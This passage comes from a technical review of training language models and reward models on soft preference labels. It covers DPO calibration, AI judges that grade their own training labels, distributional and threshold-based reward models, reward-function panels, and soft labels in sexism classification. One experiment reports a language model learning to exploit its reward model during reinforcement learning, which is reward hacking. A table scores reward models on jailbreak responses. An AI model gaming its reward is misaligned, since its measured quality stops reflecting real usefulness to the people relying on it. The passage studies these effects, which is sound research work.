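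*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also found that DPO widened the reward gap aggressively and pushed down the log-ratios of both answers. Linear mixing was more conservative but produced the worst plans, so a slowly growing reward gap does not guarantee a better model. The paper argues that open-ended writing may require lowering the probability of both answers so that the model can find better ones outside the dataset.

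Kim and colleagues measured calibration on the older preference datasets in RewardBench. They grouped the 7B models' predictions by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was 0.198 for DPO and 0.097 for graded targets. This substantial improvement helps anyone who wants to use the model's preference probabilities. It matters less for the text a model writes, because rescaling all the margins after training would change the calibration without changing the model's answers. A single rescaling could not completely fix DPO's calibration, though, because DPO was overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others.

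There is much less evidence about variation between training runs. The planning experiments had one run per setting, and Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs. The confidence intervals from Sun and colleagues and from *HelpSteer2-Preference* describe uncertainty over test prompts, not over training runs. Huang and colleagues measured variation only in logistic regression on artificial data, and their case for stability in language models is theoretical. Cho and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds, but the standard deviations for PLC-DPO and plain DPO were nearly the same.

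None of these papers changes a few labels, retrains the model and measures how much its answers change. Kim and colleagues came closest by removing the tied pairs from UltraFeedback, but they tried that only with binary labels.

### Judges that made the labels

Almost all the win rates above come from AI judges, and several of those judges, or close relatives, also supplied the training labels.

| Experiments | Who graded the training answers | Who judged the results |
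|---|---|---|
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | PaLM 2-L | PaLM 2-L |
| Kim and colleagues, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Kim and colleagues, Reddit | Reddit users | GPT-4 |
| Sun and colleagues | ArmoRM | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO versions | Paid raters | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Pang and colleagues, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 |

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model, trained on human labels, with one from Skywork whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. On difficult chat pairs labelled by humans, the two models scored within 2.2 points of each other. On pairs labelled by GPT-4, Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points. The models differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that learning a judge's tastes can look like a large gain in quality.

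The planning paper checked its judge, PaLM 2-L, against human raters on 861 pairs of plans by PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5. The judge and the raters chose the same winner 81.3% of the time. That supports using the judge to compare two existing models, but it doesn't show that the judge remains reliable for models trained on its labels. Those models may have learned to produce whatever led the judge to disagree with the raters on the other 18.7% of pairs.

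## Reward models trained on split votes

When several raters have voted on a pair, a reward model can train on the vote share instead of the winner. With linear mixing as the loss, a three-to-one vote for the short necklace answer trains the model to score it 1.1 above the long one. A two-to-two vote trains the model to give both answers the same reward, because a Bradley-Terry model assigns a probability of 0.5 only when the rewards are equal. An even split therefore gives the same training signal whether the raters found the answers nearly equal or had divergent preferences.

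Comparisons with other answers do not restore the distinction. Suppose raters also compare both necklace answers with a third, much worse one. If the necklace answers are uncontroversial, perhaps 99.8% of people prefer each one to the third. If each delights some people and annoys others, the share may be only 83%. A Bradley-Terry model fits the 83% by setting the bad answer's reward just 1.6 below the others, instead of about 6, as if it were nearly as good. Fang and colleagues saw the same compression on real votes, where training on vote shares gave smaller margins than training on majority labels.

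### Counting votes ignores how much people care

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of the problem. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received or a momentary lapse. They prove that if the data cover all pairs of answers, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

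In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and raters say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes the advice one point less useful to 80% of students and ten points more useful to the other 20%. On average it adds 1.2 points, but four in five students vote against it, so the reward model scores it 1.4 below other content. An accurate soft label does not help, because it would be 0.8, the share of students who voted against the information.

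Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average usefulness from comparisons alone, however many there are. Borda count and average usefulness rank answers in the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, but the rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, because a false vote can move the result their way.

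### Rewards as distributions

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a spread of possible rewards. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The figures of 99.8% and 83% above come from this formula. Both necklace answers have a mean of 0, the third answer has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the necklace answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. The formula gives 0.5 for the necklace pair itself in both cases, so only comparisons with other answers, or patterns learned from other prompts, can reveal the spread.

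A second version divides the probability among evenly spaced reward levels, so the distribution can have two peaks when raters split into opposing groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often form clusters or opposite poles, and that its model predicted several peaks more often for answers that divided raters more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this broader family.

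Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's conversations, where half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They mixed the halves without labeling them. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. This drop shows that the method detected the conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness instructions without access to either.

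They then scored pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Reward model trained on the mixture | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
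| Reward levels, scored by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution of scores made results worse until the researchers scored each response by the low end of its distribution. This method suits safety, where a response that some raters consider harmful deserves suspicion. In matters of taste, it would penalise the long necklace answer for annoying some readers, however much others liked it, and favour something bland. The experiment tested only reward models, so it does not show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

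### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

In the normal version, different means and standard deviations can predict the same preferences, so collecting more comparisons cannot determine which are right. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a preference of 0.76, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Bradley-Terry avoids the scaling problem because its noise has a fixed size. Since raters compare answers only within a prompt, each prompt could have its own multiplier, so a larger s on one prompt need not mean that people disagree more about that prompt than about another.

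Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that an answer's reward reaches each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then μ − τ₁ = s z₁ and μ − τ₂ = s z₂, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose an answer counts as acceptable at −1 and excellent at 1, and people rate two invented answers as follows.

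| Answer | At least acceptable | Excellent | z₁ | z₂ | s | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Divisive | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |

For the divisive answer, s = 2/(0.5 + 0.5) = 2 and μ = −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. The two answers have equal means, so a direct vote would split evenly and a Bradley-Terry model would give both the same reward. The 10th percentile score is −0.6 for the plain answer and −2.6 for the divisive one.

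In a simulation that drew the threshold labels from the true distributions, the method recovered the means and standard deviations. The real datasets have no such labels, so Fang and colleagues scored every answer with Skywork-Reward-V2 or one of two DeepSeek V4 models and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Because these labels come from one judge rather than many people, a large s may mean only that the judge's score is hard to predict. The only information about human disagreement comes from the vote shares, and the researchers had dropped the evenly split pairs.

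The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench for Llama models of three sizes. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not from people.

| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority | Normal, no thresholds | Thresholds, Skywork | Thresholds, DeepSeek Pro | Thresholds, DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
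| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

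The best version with thresholds led in every row, beating Bradley-Terry training on vote shares by 10 to 22 points on MultiPref and by 0.4 to 4.4 points elsewhere.

Fixing the scale cannot by itself explain these gains, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher mean, and multiplying all the means by a constant never changes that. The threshold labels also add information about which answers a strong judge considers good, and Skywork's model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. This extra information is the likelier cause, especially on MultiPref, the smallest dataset. But the models don't merely copy their judges, since two of the models trained with DeepSeek Flash's labels on MultiPref and HelpSteer3 scored higher than DeepSeek Flash's own 81.7%. The study does not include a Bradley-Terry model that also trained on the judges' labels, which would be the fair comparison.

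On the human preferences in a second benchmark, PPE, the 1B models with thresholds gained at most 1.3 points over Bradley-Terry training on vote shares. Neither benchmark tests whether s is larger where people disagree more, although s was added for that purpose.

The first two columns of results isolate the effect of soft labels. Reward models trained on vote shares picked the winner more often than those trained on majority labels in five of the eight rows, and had a lower squared error in six. The advantage of vote shares is therefore a little clearer for calibration than for picking winners.

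Fang and colleagues also trained a 1B language model by reinforcement learning, using the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref, and measured its quality with a separate reward model. Quality soon fell when the training reward model used majority labels, or a variance without thresholds, as the language model learned to exploit the reward. Quality held up when the reward model used thresholds.

### A panel of reward functions

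Halpern and colleagues keep rewards as single numbers but train several weighted reward functions. The predicted vote share for an answer is the total weight of the functions that score it higher than its rival. A set of functions is pairwise calibrated if these predicted shares match the shares of people who prefer each answer. If 70% of people prefer the short necklace answer, functions with 70% of the total weight should score it higher.

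A small panel can be enough, much as a small poll can be. The panel can consist of the true preferences of k people picked at random, each used as a reward function. If a share p of the population prefers one response in a pair, the squared error of the panel's vote share averages p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some panel must do at least as well as the average one, so 25 functions can reach an average squared error of 0.01. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect panel is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

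They also prove that a panel can drop reward functions that disagree strongly with the population and stay roughly calibrated, but the guarantee is weak when people are very divided. It applies to functions whose rate of disagreement with a random person exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate plus a margin, and it limits their combined weight to 1/(β − 1). In HelpSteer2, the majority side averages 74% of the votes, so even the best function disagrees with a random rater at least 26% of the time. With β at 4, the cutoff exceeds 100%, so the guarantee covers no functions. With β at 3, the functions above the cutoff could still hold half the weight.

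They train the functions one after another. The first fits the vote shares, and each later one fits the remaining error. They did this with eight copies of Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and the Reddit summaries. On held-out prompts from all four datasets, two to four functions had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward function that always picks a winner. The gains tapered off at about six functions.

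That baseline is easy to beat, because it must predict 0 or 1 even when people are divided. If the study's average majority share of 63% on MultiPref is taken at face value, the baseline's squared error is at least 0.37², or 0.137. Always predicting 0.5 would give at most 0.065. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares can predict any probability, but the study does not compare the panel with one.

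The panel does not separate near-ties from divergent preferences either. Calibration depends only on which of two answers each function ranks higher, so an even vote splits the panel in half whether the raters were nearly indifferent or strongly divided. The panel's advantage is that each function can be consistent, for example by ranking short answers higher on every prompt. The normal model draws the two rewards in a pair independently, so it cannot represent one person who likes the short answer and dislikes the long one.

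Pairwise votes are also not enough to identify groups of raters with different preferences. Suppose the vote splits evenly between every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Half the raters may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. The votes would also split evenly if all six rankings were equally common, but B would then be the favourite of a third of the raters. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for this kind of reason that raters need to compare three answers at a time.

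### Soft labels in text classification

Classifiers offer a cleaner test because their output can be compared directly with the votes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for soft labels in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, first published in November 2025. They argue that when raters legitimately disagree, the distribution of votes is the correct target, not a noisy measurement of a single truth. They trained small classifiers on fixed representations of texts and images, with ten random seeds. The distance in the table is the KL divergence between the votes and the predictions.

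| Task | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Distance, majority labels | Distance, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Objects in hard-to-classify images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels did not significantly reduce accuracy, and they clearly improved it on the first task. The predictions also moved closer to the votes on all three tasks. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in distance of 32%, but their figures for the three tasks are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%. Some reduction is expected because the model trains on the same quantity the test measures, and softening the majority-label model's predictions after training might achieve part of the reduction.

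They also checked whether the classifiers were less certain about the items that divided people. On the sentence task, the correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which still accounts for only 8% of the variance.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, looked at where the improvement occurs. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. They trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on vote shares, or with a separate output for each rater.

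The choice of labels made no clear difference to how well the models predicted the majority verdict. It also did not reliably change the overall distance between their predictions and the votes. The difference was statistically clear in only five of 16 comparisons, and in one of those the distance grew. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of eight tests, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Both effects would follow if predictions became less extreme on all comments. For example, lowering a prediction from 0.95 to 0.80 brings it closer to a two-to-one vote (0.67) and further from a unanimous one (1.0).

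The models learned little about which comments were contested. They ranked a contested comment as more uncertain than a unanimous one 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for a simple word-counting classifier. Three votes only roughly measure how divided people are, which makes this test harder. Singh and colleagues had 100 raters per item on the sentence task, where the correlation improved most. Models may need more votes to learn where people disagree.

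### Should training keep disagreement or resolve it?

Keeping every vote is hardest to justify when one answer contains a factual mistake. Suppose one answer says that 1,001 is a prime number and the other gives its factors, 7, 11 and 13. Three raters choose the correct answer and the fourth misses the error, so p is 0.75. Linear mixing then keeps the margin from growing past 1.1. A pairwise calibrated panel gives a quarter of its weight to functions that score the false answer higher. As one use for a panel, Halpern and colleagues suggest training a model on each function and picking one at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. In this case, that could produce a false answer a quarter of the time.

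The votes alone cannot prevent this, so someone has to check the arithmetic. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' account, mistakes and differences in values are both hidden context, and they can produce identical data. Taking the majority label corrects the mistake here, but it would have favored the false answer if three of the four raters had missed the error.

The Arabic study gives some idea of how often raters make plain mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga included 450 comments whose label followed clearly from the guidelines. Individual raters were right 98.3% of the time on average, and the majority was right every time. At that error rate, three raters would split on about 5% of clear comments, and soft labels would preserve those mistakes.

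They also showed the raters 96 comments a second time, a check that the preference datasets lack. Raters repeated their earlier verdict 93.4% of the time. If random errors caused all the changes, each verdict would have about a 3.4% chance of being wrong. Errors at that rate would split the vote on about 10% of otherwise unanimous comments, but the raters split on 34%. Random error therefore explains less than a third of the disagreement, though raters are probably less consistent on difficult comments than this calculation assumes.

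Using the majority label can also discard a correct vote, and a model that agrees with that vote is then marked wrong. Among the models' errors, Bazaid and Zubiaga found 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". In 14 of these, one rater had labelled the comment sexist. The guidelines counted demeaning and stereotyping women as sexism, so the outvoted raters may well have applied them correctly.

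Choosing the majority view is not neutral either. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes classical results showing that no rule for combining people's preferences is perfect. Halpern and colleagues want to preserve disagreement, but they accept that matching the vote split may be wrong on highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

Asking raters about facts and preferences separately would avoid some of these conflicts. HelpSteer2's raters already score correctness and helpfulness separately, so a designer could have someone check the answers whose correctness scores differ and keep the vote share for the rest. This works only if the dataset includes the individual ratings.
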